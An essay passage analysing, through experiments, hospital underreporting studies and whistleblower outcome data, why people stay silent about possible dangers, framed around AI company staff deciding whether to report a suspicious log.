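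But calm companions are also evidence that there is no fire. Suppose someone thinks a fire is 50% likely, and believes that another person would stay calm 20% of the time in a real fire and 90% of the time if the smoke were harmless. After seeing two calm companions, they should put the chance of a fire at about 5%. Even someone with no fear of looking foolish might reasonably go back to the questionnaire. The same reasoning goes badly wrong in the groups of three real participants, since each person may be calm only because the other two are.

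*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports a companion experiment that is even harder to explain by embarrassment in front of others. Participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure and believed either that they alone could hear it or that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Of those who thought they were alone, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The supposed others could not see the participant react, so Darley and Latané attributed the delay to a weaker sense of personal responsibility.

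People in the smoke-filled room may hold back because they are uncomfortable standing out, or seeming to tell the group what to do without the authority to do so, rather than because they are embarrassed. Many people would find it just as hard to leave a silent group if banknotes were falling past the window, or to correct an equation on the board that half the class can see is wrong, though neither act would make them look frightened. Researchers could test this explanation by having participants announce, "I'm probably being overcautious, but I'm going to check." Saying this should make leaving harder if people fear looking timid, and easier if they fear seeming bossy.

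A more basic objection is that the groups may not have made a mistake. There was no fire, and perhaps people are too easily alarmed when alone and the presence of others calms them. That is possible, but it's a weak defence of sitting in thickening smoke when checking would have taken a minute.

The better objection is that strangers filling in forms don't behave like colleagues. In ordinary life, one person asks, "Can you smell something?", another agrees, and they decide together whether to worry. A researcher who asks the person at the next desk about a gap in a log is doing much the same. This only works if the other person answers seriously rather than with a joke.

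The smoke-filled room experiment therefore shows that being with other people can keep someone quiet who would have spoken up alone. It doesn't show how many of those who stayed quiet would have spoken up if they had been certain that a mistake would have no consequences for them. Promising to forgive mistakes would do little for a person who has taken other people's calm as a sign of safety. Writing down a judgment before seeing anyone else's reaction might help that person more.

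### Whistleblowing games

Economists have built experiments in which speaking up can cost participants money. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) recruited 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, to play an employer, an employee, a prosecutor or a bystander over 30 rounds. The employer could make money by cheating at the bystander's expense. The employee could ask the prosecutor to investigate, the prosecutor could agree or refuse, and the employer could then dismiss the employee. Some employees were more productive than any replacement, so dismissing them cost the employer money. Others were less productive, and an employer who cared only about money would dismiss them whether or not they had asked for an investigation.

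The experimenters varied who was safe from dismissal. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the less productive employees and the second for the more productive ones.

| Who could not be dismissed | Reported when the employer cheated | Reported when the employer had not cheated | Share of reports that were true | Share of reports investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 71% | 93% |
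| Anyone who reported | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 58% | 65% |
| Anyone whose report the prosecutor investigated | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 54% | 79% |
| Only those whose report the investigation confirmed | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 76% | 79% |

Protecting everyone who reported led to more reports of actual cheating, but also to many false reports, mostly from weak employees who wanted to keep their jobs. Prosecutors became more selective, and the share of cheating that went undetected rose from 29% to 38%. Similarly, in Ercole's hospital model, protection increases the number of reports but not the number that management upholds.

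The false reports came partly from the game's design, which gave weak employees an obvious motive to lie. In another version, the experimenters removed most of that motive by making the replacement no better than the weak employee. Protection then raised the reporting of real cheating from about 50% to well over 90%. False reports still rose from around 5% to 61% among weak employees and 48% among strong ones. Employers also cheated somewhat less under protection, though the drop was statistically significant only for those with weak employees.

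Protecting only confirmed reports, as in the last row of the table, eliminated most false reports and hardly any true ones. But every employee in this game knew for certain whether the employer had cheated, so the false reports were lies, or at least knowing misuse of the channel. An employee who knows a report is true loses nothing under a rule that protects only people who turn out to be right. The researcher with the gap in her log has only a one-in-ten suspicion, so she would be unprotected nine times out of ten. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the rule, because confirming a report in court can leave a whistleblower waiting for years.

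The prosecutor is the only player who can make an honest mistake. Compared with ignoring a report, investigating it gained the prosecutor 10 points if the employer was guilty and lost 20 if the employer was innocent. K is therefore 2, and investigating raises the prosecutor's expected score only if the report is more than 67% likely to be true. With no protection, 71% of reports were true, so a prosecutor who wanted only points should have investigated them all, and prosecutors investigated 93%. When anyone who reported was protected, 58% of reports were true, so the same prosecutor should have investigated none, but prosecutors investigated 65%. Much like the players in the diagnosis game, they adjusted in the right direction but by much less than they should have.

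Prosecutors also remained suspicious when protection no longer made reports less reliable. When only confirmed reports earned protection, 76% of reports were true, a higher share than with no protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports from people who enjoy protection. If managers do the same, a company that makes reporting safer could end up giving its staff's concerns less weight, even when those concerns are no less accurate.

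### Rewards, and the dislike of informers

Measures other than protection can also get people to report. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found in a laboratory experiment that fines for insiders who kept quiet, rewards for those who reported and even simple commands all made reports of misconduct more likely. The result for commands is encouraging because an instruction costs almost nothing. It may also give a nervous employee an excuse, since someone who reports because the rules require it exposes less of their own judgment.

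Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested how financial rewards and the prospect of public judgment affect whistleblowing. Financial rewards substantially increased it. Public scrutiny increased it when the public could see the harm the fraud did, and reduced it when the public could not. This suggests that public scrutiny could discourage warnings from people who test AI systems before release, because the public doesn't see harm that the company has prevented.

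Rewards can also discourage reporting. Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* describes a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education could report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. When employees were first shown examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, an offer of money could make them less willing to report, apparently because they disliked being paid to harm someone. Staff can raise a concern about an AI model without accusing anybody, so the aversion may be weaker in that case, but it would return if the concern implied that a colleague had been careless.

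People can face a severe social penalty for reporting a lie even when they know it is one. Reuben and Stephenson's *Nobody likes a rat* describes an experiment in which group members could lie for personal gain and others could report them. When membership was fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies. Even groups in which nobody lied did this, which made it easier for dishonest groups to form.

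If colleagues shun a person for a correct report, forgiving mistakes cannot solve the problem. Suppose a reporter gains 2 points of standing for being right but then loses 5 because nobody wants her on the next project. A correct report therefore loses her 3 points overall, and she does better by keeping quiet however sure she is, even if a false alarm would lose her nothing. Staff at an AI company who can choose whom to work with have the same power as the groups in this experiment, although a group committed to safety might use it to keep the person who warns.

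None of these experiments sets separate penalties for honest mistakes and correct reports. An experimenter could do so by giving the employee in the Hamburg game an ambiguous clue instead of the truth, then raising only the penalty for mistaken reports. With clues of quality d' = 2 and real cheating in half the cases, the formula predicts that raising K from 1 to 5 would cut the hit rate from 84% to 58%. If people adjusted only half as far as they should, it would fall to 73%.

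### From two euros to a career

Participants in the Hamburg experiment had little money at stake. They earned €21 on average for a session of about 140 minutes, including a €12 fee for turning up. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported, compared with 1% of those who kept quiet. Dismissal cost an employee 40 points, or €2.67, and only if the computer picked that round for payment. Even in a round that counted, the expected cost of reporting was therefore less than a euro. Yet when protection removed the risk, productive employees reported 89% of cheating instead of 64%.

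So even a small loss can keep some people quiet. Reporting earned an unprotected employee in the game no money, only a clear conscience, so there was little to offset a loss. The formula depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not their size, and the Texas diagnosis game gives some support for that. Multiplying all the payoffs by six brought players only slightly closer to the best cutoff. But the payoffs were still small after the increase, so this result doesn't show how people would act with their livelihood at stake.

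Reputations also build up over time, but the Hamburg experiment deliberately prevented this. The computer formed new groups at random every round, so nobody could become known for raising false alarms. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. In a real career, one early false alarm might make colleagues doubt every later warning, which would increase the penalty. But a long career also gives people time to recover, and someone who has been right about four problems can probably be wrong about a fifth without losing much credibility.

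Students who signed up for a paid experiment may care less about the bystander than safety researchers care about the public. The instructions also avoided loaded language by having employers choose between "circle" and "triangle", although participants knew that a fictitious law forbade the triangle because it harmed the bystander. People who believe an AI system is dangerous might accept a larger personal loss to report it.

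Players in these games also knew the payoffs and got constant feedback. In the diagnosis game, they saw the result of every choice, hundreds of times, and still adjusted to the payoffs no more than about halfway. An employee who reads that her company now forgives honest mistakes has to guess whether her manager means it. She may raise only a few concerns in several years, so she has few chances to find out. She will probably adjust to the new policy more slowly than the players adjusted to their payoffs, unless she sees what happens to a colleague who raises a false alarm.

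## What hospitals show about unreported harm and delayed calls for help

The volunteers in those experiments risked a few euros. When hospital staff decide whether to speak up, their jobs may be at stake, and sometimes a patient's life. Researchers can measure how often they stay silent because doctors and nurses record what happens to each patient, such as a sudden fever or a second operation, whether or not anyone reports a problem. Months later, reviewers can read a sample of these records, list the injuries that the care caused, and check which of them staff reported. AI companies publish no such list to compare with their staff's concerns.

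Reviewers can't find harm that nobody wrote down, and with hindsight they may see harm where staff reasonably saw the normal course of an illness. Their percentage is also probably lower than the hit rate, because the hit rate counts only problems that someone had signs of, and staff can injure a patient without anyone on the ward noticing.

### Checking reports against patient records

Two of the main American studies come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), a watchdog for programs including Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. One, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), started from a nationally representative sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Earlier work had shown that 13.5% of such patients suffered an adverse event, meaning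 harm from medical care that prolonged their stay, required life-sustaining treatment, disabled them permanently or killed them. Another 13.5% suffered temporary harm that needed treatment. Either kind of harm can occur without a mistake, for example when a patient reacts badly to a correctly prescribed drug.

The investigators then asked the hospitals for their incident reports about these events. Staff had reported an estimated 14% of the events, even though all 189 hospitals in the survey had an incident reporting system.

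HHS OIG later repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The sample contained 299 harm events, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Of those 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and investigators couldn't tell whether another 16% were there, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely captured the other 94 events, or 35%.

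The increase from 14% in 2012 to somewhere between 35% and 51% in 2025 doesn't show whether staff became more willing to report harm, because the 2012 figure counts only incident reports, while the 2025 figure also counts events that hospitals picked up in other ways. Hospitals had most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). If each event came to light in only one way, all other sources, including staff reports, account for about six of the 266 events. That number could be much higher if hospitals were able to name more than one source for the same event.

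A Dutch study found even fewer reports. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 hospitals in 2004. Nurses had screened each record for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. Doctors then examined the suspicious records and found 498 adverse events. The researchers looked for those events in staff incident reports, informal complaints by patients or relatives, formal complaints, and legal claims. They found 18 of the 498, and staff had reported only 10.

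| Study | Patients | What counted as harm | What counted as capturing it | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Medicare patients leaving hospital in October 2008 | Serious or temporary harm from care | A staff incident report | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 770 Medicare patients leaving hospital in October 2018 | Serious or temporary harm from care | An incident report or any other surveillance system | 35% to 51% |
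| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 5,375 patients in 14 Dutch hospitals in 2004 | Unintended injury from care that led to disability, death or a longer stay | A staff incident report, patient complaint or legal claim | 3.6% (2.0% by staff) |

The Dutch and American figures aren't directly comparable either. The Dutch researchers chose up to 200 patients who had died and 200 who had been discharged at each hospital, so deaths were overrepresented. They also had to match reports to injuries themselves, by comparing dates and descriptions, and left out 1,236 of the hospitals' 10,668 reports. Some of these were anonymous, and a frightened nurse might prefer to report that way. The true Dutch figure is therefore probably somewhat higher than 3.6%, but the excluded reports are too few to close much of the gap.

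Dutch nurses and doctors were evidently willing to file reports, but mostly about problems other than the ones the reviewers were looking for. Of the 353 incident reports they had filed about patients in the sample, only 12 concerned an injury that the reviewers had found. The others presumably dealt with things like near misses and departures from procedure, which staff often report.

### How much of the gap is fear

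These studies rely on the reasons people gave for staying silent, so they give only a rough idea of how much silence fear causes. To measure that, a researcher would have to remove the fear on some randomly chosen wards and count how many more events staff reported there, which none of these studies did.

For the 2012 report, hospital administrators explained why staff hadn't reported the events. According to HHS OIG, they said staff didn't see 61% of all events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but hadn't this time. Any events that went unreported because of fear are most likely in that 25%, along with those missed because staff forgot or were busy. Together, the two groups make up the 86% of events that went unreported, so if the administrators were right, fear would account for at most 29% of unreported events.

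The 2025 answers leave less room for fear as an explanation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists the reasons. Staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, usually because they regarded them as known complications or side effects. They found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Hospitals didn't normally record another 16%, and some required a report only after serious injury or death. In 4%, the harm occurred after the patient had gone home. Hospitals said they should have captured 8%, and the remaining 6% have no stated reason. Even if fear explained every event in the last two groups, it would account for only about one missed event in seven.

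HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* similarly estimates that 12% of harm events met a state's requirements for outside reporting, but hospitals reported only 1%. Hospitals' own incident systems had missed most of the events that hospitals failed to report, so HHS OIG blamed failure to recognize events more than reluctance to disclose them.

These percentages may understate the role of fear, because the people giving the reasons were speaking for the hospitals. An administrator may not know that a nurse was afraid, or may know and not tell a federal investigator. Fear can also affect what people are willing to call harm. A surgeon who dreads an inquiry has a motive to decide that a torn artery was a known complication. Still, if fear caused most of the silence, a great many of the staff who apparently saw nothing to report must have been hiding their fear, perhaps even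 from themselves.

Researchers find more fear when they ask staff directly. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviews 110 articles on why health workers do or don't report incidents. The articles mentioned barriers to reporting 748 times. Fear of the consequences was the most common barrier, with 161 mentions (22%), compared with 110 for the reporting process.

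That 22% is a share of mentions, so it can't be converted into a share of unreported events. The reviewers counted every mention of fear, even when several came from the same article. Most of the articles were questionnaire studies, so the count also depends on what the researchers asked. A questionnaire with separate questions about lawsuits, blame and promotion but only one about lack of time can produce three mentions of fear and one of lack of time. The reviewers also gave small studies the same weight as large ones.

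A recent survey shows how much the wording of the question matters. For *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 872 nurses at an infectious disease hospital in China. They asked about accidents to the nurses themselves, such as needle injuries and splashes of blood, rather than harm to patients. In the previous year, 392 nurses had at least one such accident, and 232 of them failed to report one or more. About half of the 747 accidents went unreported.

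Tang and colleagues gave the 232 nurses a list of 12 possible reasons for not reporting. More nurses rated fear of being blamed or judged careless as "very much" or "extremely" important (44.8%) than any other reason. But when they had to pick one main reason, only 12.5% chose it. The same share chose not knowing how or where to report, and slightly more, 13.8%, chose the length or complexity of the process.

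Both results can be true, because a nurse may fear blame and also have no time for a long form. The 44.8% therefore probably overstates how many of these nurses would have spoken up if nobody had blamed them. The 12.5% may understate it, because some nurses may have mainly feared damage to an appraisal, contract or promotion, or colleagues or managers finding out. Neither of those two reasons ranked among the top three answers, so each was the main reason for at most 12.5% of the nurses. This means some form of fear was the main reason for between 12.5% and 37.5% of them.

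Even that range may not apply elsewhere. Tang and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies of needle injuries, which found that people most often failed to report because they weren't concerned about the injury. In their own hospital, where many patients have HIV or hepatitis, thinking the risk negligible ranked eleventh of twelve reasons. When staff already take a danger seriously, their remaining reasons for keeping quiet are more likely to be social. That may also be true of people whose job is to look for dangerous behavior in AI systems, but a hospital survey can't establish it.

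The survey also compared nurses who had reported every accident with those who hadn't. After allowing for differences in age, rank and working conditions, nurses with only a vague idea of the procedure, or none, were 56% more likely to have left an accident unreported. Those on temporary contracts were 30% more likely. Nurses who rated the hospital's attitude to safety more highly were less likely to have left an accident unreported. However, two of the six questions about that attitude concerned blame and the hospital's response to reports, so the way attitude was measured partly explains the result. Nurses who had kept quiet may also have described the hospital as harsh to justify their silence.

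If we take all the answers at face value, fear could be the main reason for anywhere from almost none to about a third of the silence. This range combines data on missed events in American hospitals with answers from nurses at one hospital in China, so it's a rough guide at best. It also covers every kind of fear, including fear of consequences unrelated to being wrong.

Some staff may also keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen if they report, and the hospital figures suggest they are often right. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed a policy after five. In the later study, HHS OIG had enough information to see what followed 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Among the Chinese nurses who kept quiet, 26.7% strongly agreed that reporting would change nothing, and 55.2% said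 hearing the outcome of a report would encourage them to make one.

### When a report is a confession

Many incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, often because of the person filing the report. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. She fears that a true report will get her punished for the overdose. She isn't risking a false alarm, because she knows what happened.

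She needs a promise that she won't be blamed for the error itself, which is what hospitals mean by a no-blame policy. A promise to forgive mistaken warnings wouldn't help her.

The types of fear in the 2017 review are consistent with this. Of the 161 mentions, 51 were of consequences in general, 30 of lawsuits, 24 of blame, 22 of other people's judgment and 10 of damage to a career. Patients sue over injuries, not unnecessary reports. The closest any mention came to fear of a false alarm was a single worry that a report might be inappropriate. Some of the vaguer mentions may include that fear too, but most of these health workers were clearly afraid of something else.

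Fear of confessing to an error can't explain all the missing reports. Becker's Hospital Review puts the preventable share of the harm in the October 2018 sample at 43%, so in the remaining cases staff probably had little to confess. The Dutch results also weaken this explanation. Doctors rated how preventable each injury was on a six-point scale, and the ten that staff had reported averaged 4.6, compared with 3.0 for the unreported injuries. If staff were mainly hiding their errors, the unreported injuries should have scored higher. But ten events are very few, and staff can also more easily recognize a preventable injury as something to report.

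An AI engineer who discovers that her own faulty code switched off a safety check is in much the same position as the nurse in the overdose case. The researcher with the gap in her log has done nothing wrong and doesn't yet know whether anything has gone wrong. In a hospital, the closest decision to hers is whether to call for help with a patient who may be fine.

### Calling the emergency team

Patients on ordinary wards often deteriorate gradually before their hearts stop. Many hospitals therefore have a team of intensive care staff, called a rapid response team or medical emergency team, that ward nurses can summon at any hour. Nurses measure each patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing at intervals and compare them with a written list of danger signs. In some hospitals, they combine the readings into an early warning score and follow a protocol for each level. Most hospitals with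 these teams also let nurses call because they are worried about a patient, even if they have no other reason.

A nurse has to decide whether to call for help before anyone knows what is wrong. A racing pulse may be the start of a cardiac arrest, or the patient may just have walked back from the bathroom. The equipment can also mislead her. In one study of continuous monitoring, 40.6% of abnormal readings came from measurement faults rather than from the patient. If the team arrives and finds nothing wrong, her colleagues know that she raised the false alarm.

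*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) measured delays in calling the emergency team at Hospital Pedro Hispano, a 345-bed hospital in Portugal. The criteria for calling the team, a doctor and a nurse trained in resuscitation, include a heart rate below 40 or above 140 and a sudden loss of alertness. The researchers examined 285 calls between January 2013 and July 2015 and counted a call as a failure if it came more than 15 minutes after the patient's recorded condition first met the criteria. They found 63 failures, or 22.1% of calls.

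All of these were late calls, because the study only covered calls that staff made. It left out patients who met the criteria if staff never called the team for them. Barbosa and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff called no team for between 30% and 78% of the patients who qualified. If those figures applied to this hospital too, staff would have called the team for between 22 and 70 of every 100 patients who met the criteria, and in time for only 17 to 55. The calculation mixes hospitals with different rules, but it shows how much a count of late calls can leave out.

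It isn't clear that the delays at this hospital caused deaths. A third of the patients with late calls died before the team left, compared with 27% of the others. By the end of their hospital stay, 54% of the patients with late calls had died, compared with 50.5% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be chance. Barbosa and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion as if late calls had raised the death rate. The study was too small to rule out a real effect, and they cite a larger body of work, including one study that linked delay to more deaths.

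Some of the late calls may have been deliberate. Nine of the 63 patients already had a documented decision to limit their treatment, and staff may tolerate worrying signs in someone close to death. The researchers also dropped 116 of the original 478 calls because the forms were incomplete. If staff kept worse records during chaotic emergencies, the true share of late calls could be quite different.

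Barbosa and colleagues suggest that the cause may be new staff not knowing the criteria or fearing an unnecessary call. They didn't ask the staff, so fear is only a guess. They also mention cuts to the hospital's training budget and the long gaps between routine checks, when nobody may notice a change.

### "We don't want to cry wolf"

Interviews give better evidence that nurses fear being wrong. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025) interviewed six nurses on the general medical wards of an Ontario hospital for *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*. One, whom they call Hannah, described the fear of summoning the team for "something I could have managed", and worried that people would put it down to her inexperience. Another, Stacy, imagined the team arriving and asking, "you guys call me again for this?" The hospital announces some calls over its loudspeakers, so people outside the ward may also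 hear about a false alarm.

Several nurses also hesitated when they knew the team was busy, in case they drew it away from a sicker patient. A false alarm can do that, and a promise not to criticize the caller wouldn't prevent it. One nurse, Laura, didn't want to call for "something silly", but knew that it might not be silly and could "lead to something terrible".

The nurses usually asked a trusted colleague's opinion before calling. Asking can improve the evidence, as it might for the researcher with the log, but it takes time that a deteriorating patient may not have, and it gives the colleague a chance to talk the nurse out of calling. Jessica said she had been nervous about calling when she worked with people who thought they could cope without help.

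Six volunteers can't show how common this is. Fitzgerald, who interviewed them, also worked on the hospital's response team, and three of the nurses knew it. They may have been too polite about the team, so the study may understate how much they feared its reaction. But one nurse, John, said he felt no real hesitation and had learned with experience to stop worrying about what people think.

The fear isn't limited to Ontario. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies with 599 participants in seven countries. In seven of the studies, staff described a fear of reprimand or of looking stupid. One nurse said, "I don't want to look like an idiot." Problems with how the hospital ran the system, such as unclear rules, poor training and too few staff, came up in 14 studies.

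Archer, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) found fear of retribution in nine of the 24 studies they reviewed in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non-Technical Skills*. (This is a different Archer from the one in 2017.) They warn that the number of studies raising a theme doesn't show how important it is. The two reviews also both include interviews with nurses at an Australian hospital by Massey and colleagues, and both quote the same remark about getting told off for wasting the emergency team's time. Adding the other review's seven studies to these nine would therefore count some of the same nurses twice.

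Staff may also fear an angry response to the call itself, whether or not they are right about the patient. In eight of the studies that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, hierarchy discouraged people from calling the emergency team. Some ward doctors took such a call as an insult, and one hospital worker recalled doctors yelling at nurses for making one. A doctor who feels that a nurse has gone over his head may be just as angry if the patient turns out to be gravely ill.

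Some nurses delay even though they aren't afraid of anyone. In five of the same 18 studies, overconfident staff believed they could manage the patient themselves or that their judgment was better than the score. Archer and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Orique and colleagues in which nurses on a post-surgical ward were less inclined to see a change as a sign of deterioration than nurses on kidney, cancer or observation wards. Vital signs vary a lot after an operation, so an unusual reading is weaker evidence of danger, which signal detection theory describes as a lower d'. In that situation, even a nurse with nothing to fear may reasonably wait for a stronger sign.

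None of these studies connects a particular late call to what the nurse was thinking at the time, so it is unknown how many of the 63 late calls in Portugal were due to fear. But the interviews show that some nurses weigh the embarrassment of a false alarm against the danger to a patient, even when they have a written list of criteria to justify the call. The researcher with the gap in her log would have no such list to justify her warning if she turned out to be wrong.

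Nurses also seem to learn what to expect after a false alarm from how the response team treats them. In one American study that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, team members sometimes complained that a call had been unnecessary, and a nurse said that colleagues who got "attitude" didn't want to call again. By contrast, when the team told Jessica, in Ontario, that she had been right to call, "it made it easier for me to want to call the next time". If a team welcomes every call, it may eventually get so many that it responds less urgently. But scolding one nurse may also deter others, since the Ontario nurses had learned most of what they knew about when to call by watching their colleagues.

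## What happened to people who raised alarms in other fields

A nurse who calls the emergency team to a patient who turns out to be fine may get a cold look. People who report fraud or safety violations by their employer risk their jobs, and many have lost them even though they were right. Records of these whistleblowers are therefore good evidence for one half of the penalty ratio, the gain or loss from a correct report, but much weaker evidence for the penalty for a false alarm, because people who raised false alarms rarely appear in them.

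### What being right cost

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowing cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the names at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, reading interviews and press coverage. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The percentages are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. At least eight people faced harassment, six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

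The sample contains only reports that succeeded, so these figures show only what happened to people who were right. At least 90% of the 30 also knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, so their position was very different from that of a researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of a problem. The lists also favor famous cases. A person whose manager quietly fixes the problem and thanks them for reporting it won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the true rate of retaliation is probably lower than in this sample.

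Beri and Baker cite Erin Brockovich as an example of how whistleblowing can help a career. She received $2.5 million from the settlement with Pacific Gas and Electric and went on to work as a clean water activist. But she is one of only two people in the sample who were definitely outsiders, so the company she exposed couldn't fire her.

Employees who exposed corporate fraud seem to have fared even worse. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In Dyck and colleagues' 2007 working paper, employees had uncovered 19% of the frauds, more than industry regulators (16%) or the media (14%). Of the 17 employee whistleblowers in their sample, 14 (82%) were reportedly fired, quit under duress or had to accept significantly altered duties. The sample is small, and employees who reported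 a fraud without any trouble may be missing from it because they never became known as the source.

Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consulting firm, points out that frauds this large must have been partly visible to several employees at each company. Those who said nothing avoided retaliation and gave up little recognition. Dyck and colleagues found that reputation was generally a weak incentive for exposing fraud, except for journalists in large cases. A journalist can build a career on a big fraud story, but an accountant who reports the same fraud has to find another employer willing to hire a known whistleblower.

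### When the law pays for a correct report

The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 of these lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012, including ones that failed. It draws on court documents from 897 employees who had first raised the issue inside the company. According to these employees, 60% of the companies ignored the report and only 6% opened an investigation. Companies fired 37% of the employees, harassed 16% and threatened 10%. Only 20% of the employees described no retaliation.

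These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and an employee whose company had dealt with the problem would have had little reason to sue. But the study followed some of the whistleblowers for years afterwards, and most recovered. Among 89 whose careers appeared on a professional networking site, the average gap before the next job was about a year. That job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. Dey and colleagues then matched 86 whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position. The whistleblowers ended up in neighborhoods where the typical income was 7% to 9% lower, which the study treats as a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The study found no increase in divorce or bankruptcy. A neighborhood's income is only a rough measure of a person's, but the result suggests that far more whistleblowers face retaliation than are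 ruined by it.

Dey and colleagues compared that loss with an expected reward of about $140,000. They multiplied the share of lawsuits that settled (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's usual cut (20%). But on these figures, more than four in five whistleblowers get nothing, and the rest get an average of $760,000, typically about four years after filing.

We can use these numbers to roughly estimate a reporting threshold. If every whistleblower loses $6,500 a year for ten years, whether or not the case settles, the total loss is $65,000. Someone whose case settles ends up $695,000 ahead, and someone whose case fails ends up $65,000 behind. K is then about 0.09, and suing pays for anyone who thinks the chance of a settlement is above 9%. Without the legal reward, even someone certain to win would lose $65,000. This estimate leaves out legal fees and stress,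 and a failed lawsuit doesn't prove that the accusation was false, but the effect of the reward is too large for these corrections to reverse.

After three appeals court decisions strengthened whistleblowers' financial incentives, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The share that settled rose by 3%, and the government spent longer investigating. This differs from the formula's prediction that a bigger reward will attract people who are less sure of their case, so a smaller share will succeed. Perhaps people with strong evidence had been holding back because a lawsuit wasn't worth the trouble. But the decisions also increased some whistleblowers' power to negotiate, which could have led to more settlements even if the evidence was no better.

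It would be hard to pay AI company staff in the same way. Fraud against the government causes a loss in dollars, and the whistleblower gets a share of the money recovered. If a researcher stops the release of a deceptive agent, there is no money to recover. Beri and Baker propose giving AI whistleblowers a percentage of any penalty that their information leads to, but a strange log entry may not involve a broken rule, so there may be no penalty to share.

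### What happens in ordinary workplaces

Famous cases and lawsuits are extreme examples of whistleblowing. Surveys of whole workplaces also include employees who mention a problem to their supervisor and hear no more about it.

One of the largest surveys of whistleblowing questioned 17,778 people at 46 organizations in Australia and New Zealand in 2017 and 2018. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reports that 7,326 of them had seen wrongdoing and 5,055 of those (69%) had reported it. Most studies find that only about half of witnesses report what they saw, and Brown warns that the organizations in this survey were probably more committed to whistleblowing than most. Even so, 42% of those who reported said their organization had treated them badly, according to HRM, an Australian human resources magazine. About 82% described some negative effect, which could be as mild as stress.

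An earlier study of the Australian public sector found less mistreatment, with 22% of whistleblowers saying managers or colleagues had treated them badly (Queensland Crime and Corruption Commission, 2007). The two surveys covered different kinds of employer, so they don't show that treatment got worse. *The good, the bad and the ugly* (Smith and Brown, 2008), a chapter on the earlier study, reports that the mistreatment came from management much more often than from co-workers. In some agencies almost nobody reported bad treatment by management, while in others up to 46% did. Reporting evidently doesn't have to lead to retaliation on that scale, although some agencies may also have had more serious wrongdoing to report.

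A 2011 national survey in the United States, summarized by the CFA Institute, found that 65% of workers who had seen wrongdoing reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation. Of the witnesses who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as the reason, or about 16% of all witnesses. A smaller survey from May 2026, commissioned by the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), found that 22% of just over 1,000 respondents had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work. A third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting it. The firm represents whistleblowers, and people often misjudge what they would do, so the older figure for actual witnesses is better evidence.

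MSPB, the board that hears US federal employees' appeals, describes a 1980 survey of those employees in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984). Among people whose employer knew they had made a report, 55% said nothing happened to them as a result, about 20% suffered reprisals or threats, and about 11% got credit from management. The remaining 14% or so had a milder bad experience, such as annoyed co-workers, so about three people had a bad experience for every one who got credit. *Blowing The Whistle* covers later surveys, in which about a third of people identified as having made a report perceived threats or reprisals in both 1992 and 2010. Respondents still rated saving lives as more important to their decision than any punishment or reward, which supports the earlier point that a formula based only on self-interest overstates how often people stay silent.

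| Whose experience | What counted as harm | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employees identified as the source, 1980 (MSPB) | Reprisal or threat of reprisal | About 20% |
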